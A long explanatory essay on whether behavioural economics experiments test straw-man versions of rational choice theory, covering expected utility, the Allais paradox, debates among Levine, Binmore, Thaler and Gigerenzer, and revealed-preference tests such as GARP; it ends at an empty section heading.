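# Do behavioural economics experiments test straw-man models of rationality?

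## What is the charge, and which models of rationality does it concern?

Behavioural economics is the branch of economics that uses psychology to explain how people choose. Much of its evidence comes from experiments. Researchers offer volunteers a bargain, a gamble or a delayed payment, or ask them a question about probability, and compare their responses with a benchmark, the prediction of a model of rational choice. Since the 1970s these comparisons have produced many anomalies, meaning repeatable results that the model, with its usual supporting assumptions, does not predict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler won Nobel prizes in economics for work in this field, in 2002 and 2017 respectively.

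Some economists and psychologists think the benchmark is wrong. They say that economists do not hold the model, that the experiment does not meet the conditions under which it applies, or that a sensible person has no reason to obey it. If they are right, the volunteers would have been judged irrational however sensibly they behaved, and the experimenters have refuted a straw man, a weak version of an opponent's view chosen because it is easy to refute.

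Complaints about "economic man" are much older than the experiments. In 1898 the American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the theory of the day for picturing a human being as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains", a globule of desire that outside forces push about and leave unchanged. His main objection was that economists treated human nature as passive and fixed, with no history or habits, though people now quote the phrase to mock excessive cleverness. The objection still partly applies, since economists mostly go on taking people's wants as given. The economist David Levine (2012), in *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?*, allows that historians can argue over how well the caricature fitted the economics of 1898, but denies that it fits the economics of today. Judging whether he is right requires knowing what today's model contains.

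### The standard model in layers

The standard model in economics describes a person with stable, consistent preferences who chooses the best available option given their beliefs. It is more a set of assumptions that build on one another than a single theory. A person can accept the basic assumptions and doubt the ones built on them, and most experiments bear on only one or two.

The most basic model of rationality sets two conditions on preferences. They must be complete, meaning that, faced with any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. For any finite list of options, these conditions are enough to give each option a number, its utility, such that the person always picks an option with the highest number. Economists start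 from consistent choices and show that the person acts as though maximising something, rather than starting from a quantity of pleasure and deducing choices from it. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2005) insists on this order of reasoning in *Economic man – or straw man?*, and adds that no economist believes people have "little utility generators in their heads".

The next layer, expected utility theory, deals with risk. It holds that a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. If a gamble gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its value is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where u is the person's utility function. Theorems going back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s derive this formula from conditions on preferences. In *The Allais Paradox*, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2018) sets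 out a version whose conditions are completeness, transitivity, a technical requirement of continuity, and the independence axiom. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers. In symbols, for any gambles p, q and r and any fraction α strictly between 0 and 1, the person weakly prefers p to q if and only if they weakly prefer αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

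Expected utility theory allows for caution. Richard McKenzie, an economist writing for Econlib, used to offer MBA students a choice between $800 for sure and an 85 per cent chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $850 on average, yet between 70 and 85 per cent of the students took the $800. A choice violates the theory's axioms only if no utility function could produce it, and this one can be produced by a utility equal to the square root of the money. The $800 then has a utility of about 28.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 26.9.

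For choices over time, economists usually add exponential discounting. A payoff t periods away is worth δᵗ times what it would be worth now, where δ is a fixed fraction. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and has a δ of 0.9 per week. This person prefers $100 today to $110 next week, which is worth only $99 to them now. Delaying both payments by a year shrinks their values by the same factor, so the person still prefers the $100. Someone who takes the $100 today but would wait the extra week for $110 when both payments are a year later does not discount exponentially.

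Beliefs have their own rule, Bayesian updating, which specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives an example in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018). A disease affects one person in ten. A test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it, but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of those who do not. Among 100 people, 9 of the 10 sick and 9 of the 90 healthy will test positive, so someone who tests positive has a one-in-two chance of being ill.

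The last layer covers situations in which the outcome depends on what other people do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Levine describes it as the state in which players have nothing left to learn about one another, which suggests why critics care whether laboratory subjects have had any practice.

Werner Güth and coauthors first ran the ultimatum game as an experiment in 1982. One player proposes how to split, say, $10. The other either accepts, and both collect their shares, or refuses, and neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the responder plans to refuse anything below $4, and the proposer offers $4, then neither gains by deviating, because a lower offer earns the proposer nothing and a higher one gives money away. The same reasoning works for any other figure, so, as Binmore says, every possible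 division is a Nash equilibrium of this game. To get a sharper prediction, theorists use a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which play must also be an equilibrium in every later stage of the game. A responder who wants only money does better to accept an offer of one cent than to refuse it. The plan to refuse was therefore an empty threat, and the proposer, knowing this, offers a cent.

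### Selfishness is an extra premise

The one-cent prediction needs a premise that appears in none of the layers, namely that the players care only about their own money. This is an auxiliary assumption, which a theorist needs to derive a prediction from the theory but which is not part of the theory. Someone who consistently gives half of every windfall to a stranger can have complete and transitive preferences. In her summary of the record in *Economics*, the economist Sylvie Thoron (2017) reports that proposers in real ultimatum games offer nearly 40 per cent and responders generally refuse offers below 20 per cent. The model may therefore be wrong about what people want rather than about how they reason.

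Behavioural economists have not always kept rationality and selfishness apart. Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran bargaining and contribution games in fifteen small-scale societies and presented the results as a rejection of the "selfishness axiom". In a commentary on that article, Binmore replied that orthodox theory has no such axiom and that how far people maximise income is an empirical question. Two other commentators, Burnham and Kurzban, complained that the axiom had failed so often since the 1960s that another failure taught little. Yet Henrich's team did not invent the idea that standard theory assumes selfishness. Levine quotes Thaler and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan listing "unbounded selfishness" among the traits of the standard economic model, next to unbounded rationality and unbounded willpower.

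Binmore is right about the logic. But a theory that assumes nothing about what people want predicts very little in a game until someone specifies the payoffs, and the critics specify them much as their opponents do. Levine, for example, also assumes that subjects care only about taking home as much money as possible when he sets out to show that Nash equilibrium works well in the laboratory. Both sides can reasonably use this assumption for convenience, but it may be wrong to blame the rest of the model when the assumption fails.

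### A violation worked through: the Allais problem

Some anomalies do not depend on selfishness. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous one in 1952 and published it the next year. It involves two choices, which Allais posed using sums of 100 million and 500 million francs and textbooks tend to restate in dollars.

In one, the options are:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

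In the other, they are:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. With A they avoid any risk of walking away from a fortune with nothing, while between C and D the chances look about the same and the prize in D is far larger. But no utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B means

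u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(1) from each side leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other. The shape of u never entered the argument, so no degree of risk aversion helps.

A lottery with a hundred numbered tickets makes the structure easier to see.

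| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, A and C both pay $1 million, while B and D both offer a gamble, L, that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. The choice between A and B is therefore between $1 million and L, each mixed with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. The choice between C and D is also between $1 million and L, but each is mixed with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, the part common to both options cannot affect the choice, so a person who picks A over B must pick C over D.

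The share of people who break the rule varies with who is asked and when. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisted* (2022), a blog post by the economist Timothy Taylor, quotes an account in which Leonard Savage, one of the main developers of expected utility theory, chose A and D, as did most of the participants Allais questioned at a Paris conference in 1952. According to the same account, about 65 per cent of those Allais polled afterwards broke the rule. Mongin, working from the few lines Allais published on the poll in 1979, gives 46 per cent. In the more careful experiments of the late 1960s and 1970s, violation rates ranged from 27 to 61 per cent, and most were below 42 per cent.

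### What a failed prediction refutes

The choice of A and D counts against expected utility as a whole, but the data do not quite establish that those people violated independence. Describing B as "an 11 per cent chance of L, otherwise $1 million" assumes that people treat a two-stage gamble as the same thing as the one-stage gamble with the same overall odds, which Mongin calls the principle of compound lotteries. They may have violated independence, the compound-lottery principle, or both. Most decision theorists blame independence, partly, Mongin suggests, because the mathematics of alternative theories is easier if they keep the other principle.

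Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, points out in *Method in Experiment* (2002) that an experimenter never tests a hypothesis alone. The test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the payoffs are large enough for subjects to care about, that the instructions are clear, and that the subjects are of a suitable kind. If the hypothesis and these assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, it follows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

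Smith considers the most common excuse for a failed prediction, that the payoffs were too small. Suppose the experimenter responds by multiplying the payoffs and running the experiment again. If the prediction fails again, a defender of the theory can ask for still larger payoffs, and no result will ever count against the theory. If the prediction succeeds at some multiple, the theory gets little credit, because it didn't specify that multiple. Smith finds it "something of a minor scandal" that economists whose models give the same optimum at any payoff object that payoffs are too low, when they could be building the effort of thinking into their models.

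Blaming an auxiliary assumption can still be legitimate. In 1905 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of electrons that contradicted Einstein's special relativity. Einstein accepted that the deviations were systematic, but said that either the theory or an unrecognised source of error could be responsible. Alfred Bucherer then improved the technique and got results that agreed with Einstein's theory. Smith therefore advises economists to argue less about who has refuted whom and to run a new experiment that varies the suspect assumption.

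The Allais problem has now been tested under many such variations. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the paradox "fragile". It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical, and when the experimenter presents plain probabilities instead of a two-stage gamble. This weakens the claim that people have a fixed preference for A and D. It gives expected utility theory little support, though, because on the usual reading choices should not depend on how the same odds are described.

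### Describing and prescribing

An economist can use expected utility theory descriptively, to forecast what people will do, or normatively, to work out what a consistent person ought to do. When used descriptively, the theory may be a deliberate simplification. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's prize, called the assumption of perfect rationality "common and fruitful" while crediting the work that documented systematic departures from it. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, said that the theory began as a normative model of an idealised decision maker, not a description of real people.

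This distinction determines what an experiment can show. If half the subjects choose A and D, expected utility predicts those subjects' choices poorly, but counting them doesn't show whether they reasoned badly. Allais was interested in the second question. Mongin shows from the conference record and Allais's writings that his target was "the rational man" and not "the real man". Prudent people who understood probability chose A and D, and Allais took this as a reason to doubt the axiom. The problem took on its present role as an empirical refutation only with Kahneman and Tversky's work of the late 1970s.

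### Three charges

The straw-man complaint therefore comes in three forms, and they need different answers.

The descriptive charge is that economists do not hold the model the experiment rejects. For example, a researcher might see people turn down insulting offers and declare economic man dead, although no axiom required them to be greedy. Levine makes this charge broadly, arguing that mainstream economics assumes unlimited self-control but not unlimited rationality or selfishness. Binmore makes it about selfishness in particular. This is the only one of the three charges that is literally an accusation of building a straw man.

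The design charge is that the experiment does not meet the conditions under which the model is meant to apply, as when students get one try at an unfamiliar game for small sums. Binmore argues that nobody defends income maximisation as a model of inexperienced subjects' behaviour, and that well-paid subjects with enough practice learn to play income-maximising equilibria in a wide variety of games. McKenzie makes a looser version of the charge, arguing that experimenters create irrationality when they prevent people from learning, seeing what others do and correcting mistakes.

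The normative charge is that violating the model is not a failure of reason. On this view, an experimenter is wrong to mark down someone who picks A and D because they value certainty. Gigerenzer, the charge's best-known advocate, argues that a statistical principle does not become a norm for every situation just because it is a theorem. He uses the term "bias bias" for the habit of seeing systematic error where there is only random error or no verifiable error.

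These critics disagree about the standard model. Levine and Binmore want to protect it from what they see as misrepresentation. Gigerenzer, following the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, wants to replace it for most real decisions. He accuses behavioural economists of being too attached to it, since they keep *Homo economicus* as the ideal and find fault only with people. An anomaly that persisted despite high stakes and long practice would count against Binmore's position but would not affect Gigerenzer's objection.

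## Did economists ever hold the model that the experiments reject?

The charge that behavioural economists misdescribe standard economics is aimed at Thaler and Mullainathan's description of an agent with unbounded rationality, willpower and selfishness. Levine accepts only the willpower part of that description. He says that the person in a modern model is unsure about nearly everything, and that economists study how well that person copes.

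The two sides are fairly close on selfishness. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, allowed *Homo economicus* to act altruistically, especially towards friends and family, as long as self-interest remained the main motive. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998), in *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics*, had already granted that conventional economists recognise simple altruism, for example when they study bequests. They thought these economists overlooked reciprocal fairness, in which people are kind to those who treat them fairly and will pay to punish those who do not, even when bargaining with strangers. Levine (2010), in *David Levine on Behavioral Economics*, a contribution to an online symposium, argues that economists had studied social preferences, which take account of other people's payoffs, for decades before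 anyone presented them as a refutation of standard theory. He adds that people give only a small part of their income to charity, so a model that ignores generosity may often be accurate enough. None of these writers believes that people are wholly selfish, or that economists think so, but they disagree about how often an economist can safely leave other motives out. "Unbounded selfishness" was therefore an exaggeration, and Thaler's 2016 definition is fairer.

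Rationality is harder to settle because the two sides mean different things by it. Levine considers the claim that people do the best they can given their beliefs close to a tautology, and on its own an "empty theory". It can explain why someone sells all their shares by assuming they believe the market will fall, or why someone spends all their money by assuming they believe the world is about to end. The theory gets content only when economists say where beliefs come from. For experienced people, they usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the probabilities people have in mind match the real ones. An investor with rational expectations doesn't know whether shares will rise tomorrow, only that the chances are about even.

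Levine is right that this falls well short of omniscience. But Thaler objects that the model makes no allowance for how hard a problem is. A bright six-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but even grandmasters cannot play chess perfectly. If they could, every game would have the same result, but White wins some, Black wins some and many are drawn. Economists nonetheless assume that people are as good at working out how much to save for retirement as at deciding how many eggs to buy, which Thaler calls "preposterous". Levine answers that people learn, and he limits his claim to those who have had the chance to do so. That argument applies better to buying eggs than to saving for retirement, which most people do only once.

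### An empty theory or a false one

Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler took their account of the standard model from economists who used it. They quoted Gary Becker, who had written that people maximise utility from stable preferences and gather the optimal amount of information, and they went through the principles in a textbook by Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. Posner replied in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review* with *Rational Choice, Behavioral Economics, and the Law*, where he defined rationality as choosing the best means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. On that definition, a taste for fairness or revenge is one more end, and a person who rejects an insulting offer in the ultimatum game gets something they want. He also complained that behavioural economists had catalogued another theory's failures without offering a theory of their own.

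Jolls and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They wrote that rationality is not yet a theory, and that it predicts nothing until an economist adds auxiliary assumptions. The word can mean obeying the axioms of expected utility, responding to incentives, being consistent, promoting one's own welfare, or achieving one's goals, even harmful ones. If it means only that people choose what they prefer, then even someone who drinks all the castor oil they can get is rational, provided they like the taste. Jolls and colleagues concluded that "a theory with infinite degrees of freedom is no theory at all".

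Much of the dispute arises because the assumption that people have complete and transitive preferences is hard to test on its own. Hardly any single choice can contradict it, though a set of choices can. If an economist adds that people want only money, or that they have rational expectations, the model makes more predictions. Some of these fail, but the model's defenders can blame the added assumption. Vernon Smith's point that a failed prediction never shows which premise was false gives them some support. Defenders who make the descriptive charge go further and say that economists never held the false premise.

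Voting is a good example. One vote almost never decides a national election, so anyone who votes only to affect the result and finds the trip at all inconvenient should stay at home. Millions vote anyway. Jolls and colleagues argue that if this is a paradox, it counts against the rationality assumption, and if it is not, because people enjoy voting or feel they ought to, it is unclear what the assumption predicts. It might predict that fewer people will vote when it snows, but if turnout were unusually high in a snowstorm, an economist could say that voting had seemed especially valiant that day.

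Levine and a colleague, Thomas Palfrey, tested a sharp version of the theory in an experiment they published in 2007. They divided students at the University of California, Los Angeles into two parties of unequal size, with between three and fifty-one voters in an election, and let each student vote for their own party or abstain. Every member of the winning party received 37 cents, and a tie split the prize. A vote that turned a defeat into a tie, or a tie into a win, was therefore worth 18.5 cents to the person who cast it. Voting also cost each student a random amount between nothing and 18.5 cents, which only that student knew. Someone who wants only money should vote if

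cost < 18.5 cents × (chance that the vote changes the result).

That chance depends on how many other people vote, which depends on what they think their own chances are. Levine and Palfrey needed a computer to find the Nash equilibrium and did not expect students to work it out, so they gave each student fifty elections to learn. Levine reports that the theory predicted the students' behaviour very accurately.

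Levine concedes that the assumption of pure greed is "not entirely plausible". It did little harm in this laboratory because the experimenters had supplied the motive themselves. Collins (2016), in *Levine's Is Behavioural Economics Doomed?*, a review on his blog, objects that Levine never addresses why the result does not carry over to real elections. The model that correctly predicts the 37-cent election still implies that almost nobody should vote in a presidential election.

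Jolls and colleagues describe a similar contrast within a single study. The experimenters gave tokens to half of a class of forty-four students at Cornell University, told each student privately how much cash a token would be worth to them, and let them trade. The price was exactly what theory predicted, and the tokens went to the students who valued them most. The experimenters then repeated the exercise with coffee mugs. They distributed the mugs at random, so about half should have changed hands, but only 15 per cent did, and owners asked for more than twice what the others would pay. A person with complete and transitive preferences can still become fond of a mug on receiving it. The result counts against a further claim, that the most someone will pay for an object is about the same as the least they would accept for it. Whether the experiment tested a straw man depends on whether economists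 made that claim.

### What economists assumed when they did economics

Economists did hold the model, or something that implies it. One of the three "fundamental principles of economics" in Posner's textbook is that cost means opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up. An owner who keeps a mug gives up the money it would fetch, so keeping it costs as much as buying it. If an object is too cheap to affect anyone's wealth, people should then be willing to sell it for roughly what they would pay for it. The same principle implies that people ignore sunk costs, which they can no longer recover. In a study that Jolls and colleagues cite, experimenters gave randomly chosen theatre patrons a discount on a season pass. The price should not have affected attendance once everyone had paid, but those who had paid less came to fewer performances.

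Posner had the best evidence for the principle that people buy less of a good when its price rises, but this principle does not show that anyone is optimising. Becker had proved in 1962 that people who choose at random will also tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, because their money runs out sooner. Levine uses the same line of work to warn his own side that a successful prediction about a market does not establish that the people in it are sophisticated, since even naive machines with limited budgets will reach the equilibrium of a simple competitive auction.

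Stock markets provide a stricter test than demand curves. The economists who found the anomaly there held the standard model themselves and expected it to fit. Over the seventy years before Jolls and colleagues wrote, American shares had returned about six percentage points a year more than safe government bills. A dollar put into shares in 1926 had become more than $1,800 by the end of 1997, while a dollar put into bills had become less than $15. Theory predicts some reward for risk, but in 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott concluded that no plausible degree of dislike for risk among investors could explain one this large.

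Jolls and colleagues did cite economists who suited their argument. Becker and Posner both worked at the University of Chicago and applied the economic approach more widely than most of their colleagues did, and the article acknowledges that some of Becker's applications are contentious. A game theorist could fairly object that Becker and Posner did not represent frontier research in 1998. Levine makes a similar objection, calling it a "false premise" that economists see people as frictionless maximising machines. But he also says that most undergraduate textbooks are "decades out of date" and that it is dangerous to learn economics from them. This weakens his defence, because far more people learn economics from those textbooks than from research papers, and an experimenter who tests the textbook model is testing something economists teach.

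Economists also have an older way to use a model without believing it. In the 1940s Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, asked the owners of firms how they decided how much to produce and whom to hire. Their answers did not resemble the theory, in which a firm expands until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. Fritz Machlup replied that owners could get close to the right answer by intuition. In the best-known version of this defence, published in 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His example was an expert billiard player, who does not solve equations but whose shots an observer can predict very well by supposing that he does.

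Thaler objects that Friedman's example was an expert, whereas economists apply their theory of lifetime saving to the typical citizen. He adds that even experts do not optimise when the problem is as hard as chess. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler gave a simpler answer in 1998, when they accepted, for the purposes of their article, Friedman's rule that a theory should be judged by its predictions. If a model is only a device for prediction, a failed prediction should count against it. The "as if" defence therefore protects a theory from Lester's interviews but not from failed predictions such as those in the mug experiments and the equity premium.

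Thaler traces the confusion to economists' use of one theory for two jobs, "to characterize optimal behavior and to predict actual behavior". Earlier writers had kept these apart. Irving Fisher, who in 1930 gave the first modern account of choice over time, doubted that it described most people. His example was a farmer who never mended his leaky roof, because he could not stop the leak when it rained and there was no leak to stop when it was dry. After the Second World War economists wanted more mathematical rigour, and Thaler thinks rational models became standard because they were the easiest to solve. He notes that physicists also begin with objects falling in a vacuum, but never denied that air exists. He presents his explanation for the spread of rational models as a conjecture about motives. It does explain why economists who knew that people make mistakes went on publishing predictions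 for people who make none.

Thaler had already told his critics that they were defending the wrong position. In *Richard Thaler's Rejoinder to the TOTM Free to Choose Symposium* (2010), which responded to a symposium that included Levine, he said that he tries to avoid the word "rational" and cares whether rational choice models describe behaviour. He tells his students to strive to maximise expected utility themselves, but to use prospect theory to predict what someone else will do. (Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and weight probabilities unevenly.) He also denied that the field rests on laboratory studies. Only five of the nineteen columns on anomalies he had written for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* relied on them, and many of the others used data from financial markets.

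Thaler picked the cases in that count himself, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. It still matters for the descriptive charge, because economists have always claimed to explain the prices of shares and currencies. Thaler's example of the extended warranty shows why they could not easily give up the descriptive reading. Suppose shoppers will pay $100 for a warranty worth $50 to them on average. Competition may lower the price only to $90, since warranties are expensive to sell, and people will still buy something they would refuse if they maximised expected utility. Thaler did not think this proved a case for regulation, but he thought it removed the easy argument that people in a competitive market always choose what is best for them. Economists who made that argument needed the model to be true of actual shoppers.

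### A theory about choices and nothing else

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), which had circulated since 2005, the Princeton theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give a stronger reason for denying that psychologists can refute economics. They argue that the two fields ask different questions, and that neither offers a general model of human nature that competes with the other's. Economists, in their account, want to predict how choices respond to changes in incentives and opportunities, and use a utility function to summarise what a person would choose, not to describe what goes on in the person's head. As the economist Noah Smith noted in Noahpinion's *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they accept that psychology can be useful and that economists commonly draw on it for inspiration. But they deny that a brain scan or a report of someone's feelings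 can show an economic model to be wrong.

If they are right, their conclusion rules out much of neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study economic decisions. It affects the experiments in this dispute much less, because people who pick A and D in the Allais problem, responders who refuse an offer and students who keep a mug are all making choices. Only answers to questions such as "How likely is it that this patient is ill?" fall outside the rule, and an experimenter can bring them inside it by letting people bet on their answers. Slides for a talk based on the two theorists' joint work, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, describe two approaches to behavioural economics, one of which studies choices and extends the standard methods to motives that economists often ignore. Gul and Pesendorfer had followed this approach in a model of temptation, in which a person may prefer a shorter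 menu because it leaves out a dish they would struggle to resist. So theorists working strictly from choices have learned to do without even the assumption of unlimited self-control that Levine concedes.

Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), accepts the logic up to a point, since nobody would need to read a study of cats to reject the claim that it had disproved a theorem about prime numbers. But he objects that economists do make assumptions about beliefs, and that psychologists can show those assumptions are false. Levine's account of economics strengthens this objection, because he thinks the theory's content lies in how people form beliefs. An economist who relies on rational expectations is making a claim about people's minds. In *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (2009), Burkhard Schipper argues from within economic theory that standard economics already makes meaningful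 use of evidence other than choices, and has to, because it has parts that no procedure for observing choices could reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer's essay therefore works better as a proposal for how economists should proceed than as a report of what they had been doing.

### Who converted whom

Fudenberg (2005), in *Advancing Beyond "Advances in Behavioral Economics"*, observed that behavioural economics had grown from a niche topic into one well represented in all the major journals. Ten years later, in a lecture to the American Economic Association, Raj Chetty advised economists to stop arguing about foundations and to treat a psychological factor like any other modelling choice, including it where it improves a prediction or a policy. He applied this approach to how much people save, how much they work and where they live.

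The philosopher and economist Erik Angner (2019) argues in *We're all behavioral economists now* that the mainstream changed its mind, since Chetty's advice is what behavioural economists had recommended all along. A common reading is instead that the mainstream has simply absorbed what was good in behavioural economics. On this reading, economists can handle social preferences by adding a term to the utility function, forget other findings that failed to replicate, and add the rest to their toolkit. If that were the whole story, there would never have been much of a conflict, and the descriptive charge would be largely right. Angner finds it hard to believe that one or more generations of economists could have argued so fiercely because they misunderstood their own subject.

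That last argument is weak, because Levine's complaint is that the two camps talk past each other, and academics have done that for longer than a generation before. Angner relies more on history. He says that neoclassical economists of the mid-twentieth century built their theory in reaction to an older psychology of pleasure and pain, and refused on principle to refer to anything unobservable in a person's head. He argues that they could not consistently add such things whenever it was convenient, while behavioural economists can use the standard model whenever it works. This depends on a strict definition of "neoclassical" that fits Gul and Pesendorfer better than it fits most economists who estimate saving rates, and even Gul and Pesendorfer would allow any factor that shows up in choices. Levine also claims that many behavioural ideas were in mainstream models long before behavioural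 economics had a name.

Still, Angner is right about the order of events in applied work. Chetty would have had no reason to recommend adding inertia and framing to models of saving if economists already routinely included them. The ordinary applied model left them out, so experimenters who found their effects in the 1980s and 1990s were correcting a real omission. An experimenter who announces today that economics has collapsed because people are not perfectly rational maximisers is criticising a kind of economics that Chetty and others have moved beyond.

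Critics of behavioural economics can also attack straw men. Collins agrees with Levine that many applications of behavioural economics give rationality too little weight, but finds Levine's book "littered with straw man arguments". Levine uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, to correct those who think that war and poverty prove people irrational. Collins asks who thinks this, since most behavioural economists know the game well. Levine also writes that the field is concerned with a few irrational people, or with people in extraordinary circumstances. Collins replies that buying a car and planning for retirement are neither rare nor extraordinary, though each person gets few attempts at them. In the 2010 symposium, Levine described admirers of behavioural economics who conclude that "all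 of economics must be wrong". Some readers of popular books may think so, but Matthew Rabin, one of the field's leading theorists, had written in 2002 that "most mainstream economic assumptions are great".

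## Do people pass the weakest test of rational choice?

Economists who reject unlimited selfishness and perfect foresight still hold that people have preferences and act on them consistently. This is the most basic part of the standard model, and experimenters can test it while assuming almost nothing about what people want. A subject can be greedy or generous, cautious or reckless, and still pass if a single, unchanging utility function could account for all their choices.

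### Two shopping trips that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper spends $20 on fruit on Monday and another $20 on Tuesday, after the prices of apples and pears have swapped.

| Day | Apple | Pear | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 4 apples, 8 pears | $13 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 9 apples, 2 pears | $16 |

If more fruit is better than less, the shopper must prefer Monday's basket, because on Monday they could have had Tuesday's basket and $7 worth of extra fruit. But they must also prefer Tuesday's basket, because on Tuesday they could have had Monday's basket and $4 worth of extra fruit. No utility function can rank each basket above the other. If the shopper had instead bought 8 apples and 6 pears on Monday, and 6 apples and 8 pears on Tuesday, each basket would have cost $22 on the other day. The choices would then be compatible,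 because the shopper could not have afforded either basket on the day they bought the other.

The shopper in the table broke the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A person reveals a preference for A over B by choosing A when they could have afforded B, or through a chain of such choices, such as picking A over C and C over B. GARP requires that someone who has revealed a preference for A over B never chooses B when A would have cost strictly less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from ordinary budget lines obey GARP if and only if they maximize some continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good. An experimenter can therefore test whether such a function exists without guessing its shape.

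Few people make dozens of choices without contradicting themselves, so economists also measure how inconsistent each person is. One measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1972. To calculate it, economists shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the fraction of the budget that remains. If the shopper had slightly less than $16 each day instead of $20, Monday's basket would be too expensive on Tuesday and the contradiction would disappear. As $16 is 80 per cent of $20, the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and a score of 0.8 means that inconsistency may have wasted up to a fifth of the budget, though the index doesn't show whether people lose such money in practice. One large contradiction can lower the index more than many small ones, and there is no natural threshold for a good enough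 score. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, and many experimenters use his figure.

### Consistent givers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the axiom to generosity. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied what a token was worth to each. In one problem a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two if passed on, so giving the partner a dollar cost the student 50 cents. In other problems giving a dollar cost as little as 25 cents or as much as $4. Each student faced eight or eleven such problems, and the experimenters paid out the student's choice in one of them in real money.

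Eighteen students broke at least one of the consistency axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, but for fourteen of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the problem. Only three scored below 0.95 on Afriat's index, where 1 means fully consistent. Preferences differed widely across the whole group. Forty students kept everything at every price, twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, and eleven gave the tokens to whichever person could get more for them. Most of the others came close to one of these patterns.

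This supports Binmore's point that a generous person need not be irrational. But Andreoni and Miller also found behaviour that the usual form of the model cannot describe. In an extra task for one group, students received fixed allocations, such as 10 points for themselves and 130 for their partner, and chose how much each point would be worth. Twenty-three per cent gave up some of their own money to reduce their partner's. A utility function can describe such spite or envy, but not one that always rises with both payoffs.

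### How hard is the test?

Passing the test means little if almost anyone would pass. A shopper who picked a random point on each of the two budget lines above would contradict themselves only one time in nine. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many fail. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 such people, 78 per cent failed with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven. Chance therefore doesn't explain the students' record, although economics students with calculators are about as favourable a sample for the model as one could find.

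Other tests have been easier to pass, or subjects have done worse on them. Andreoni and Miller describe a study by James Cox that supported rational choice, but only 49 per cent of random choosers would have failed its test. In a study by Aurelio Mattei, with eight goods and twenty budgets, 99 per cent of random choosers would have failed, and between 30 and 50 per cent of the real subjects failed.

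Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, when the number of budgets stays fixed, adding goods makes the test weaker, even though the choice is harder to think through. In their example with two budgets, about 82 per cent of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95 per cent do when there are three. To violate GARP, a person must buy a basket that would have been cheap at some other set of prices, which means loading it with the goods that were cheap then. Someone who spreads their money at random over many goods rarely does this. With 24 goods, ten shopping trips and prices about as varied as those in American grocery records, 99.96 per cent of random shoppers would look rational. More trips make the test stricter, but Crawford and Tian find that adding goods soon undoes the gain.

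### A test on the Dutch public

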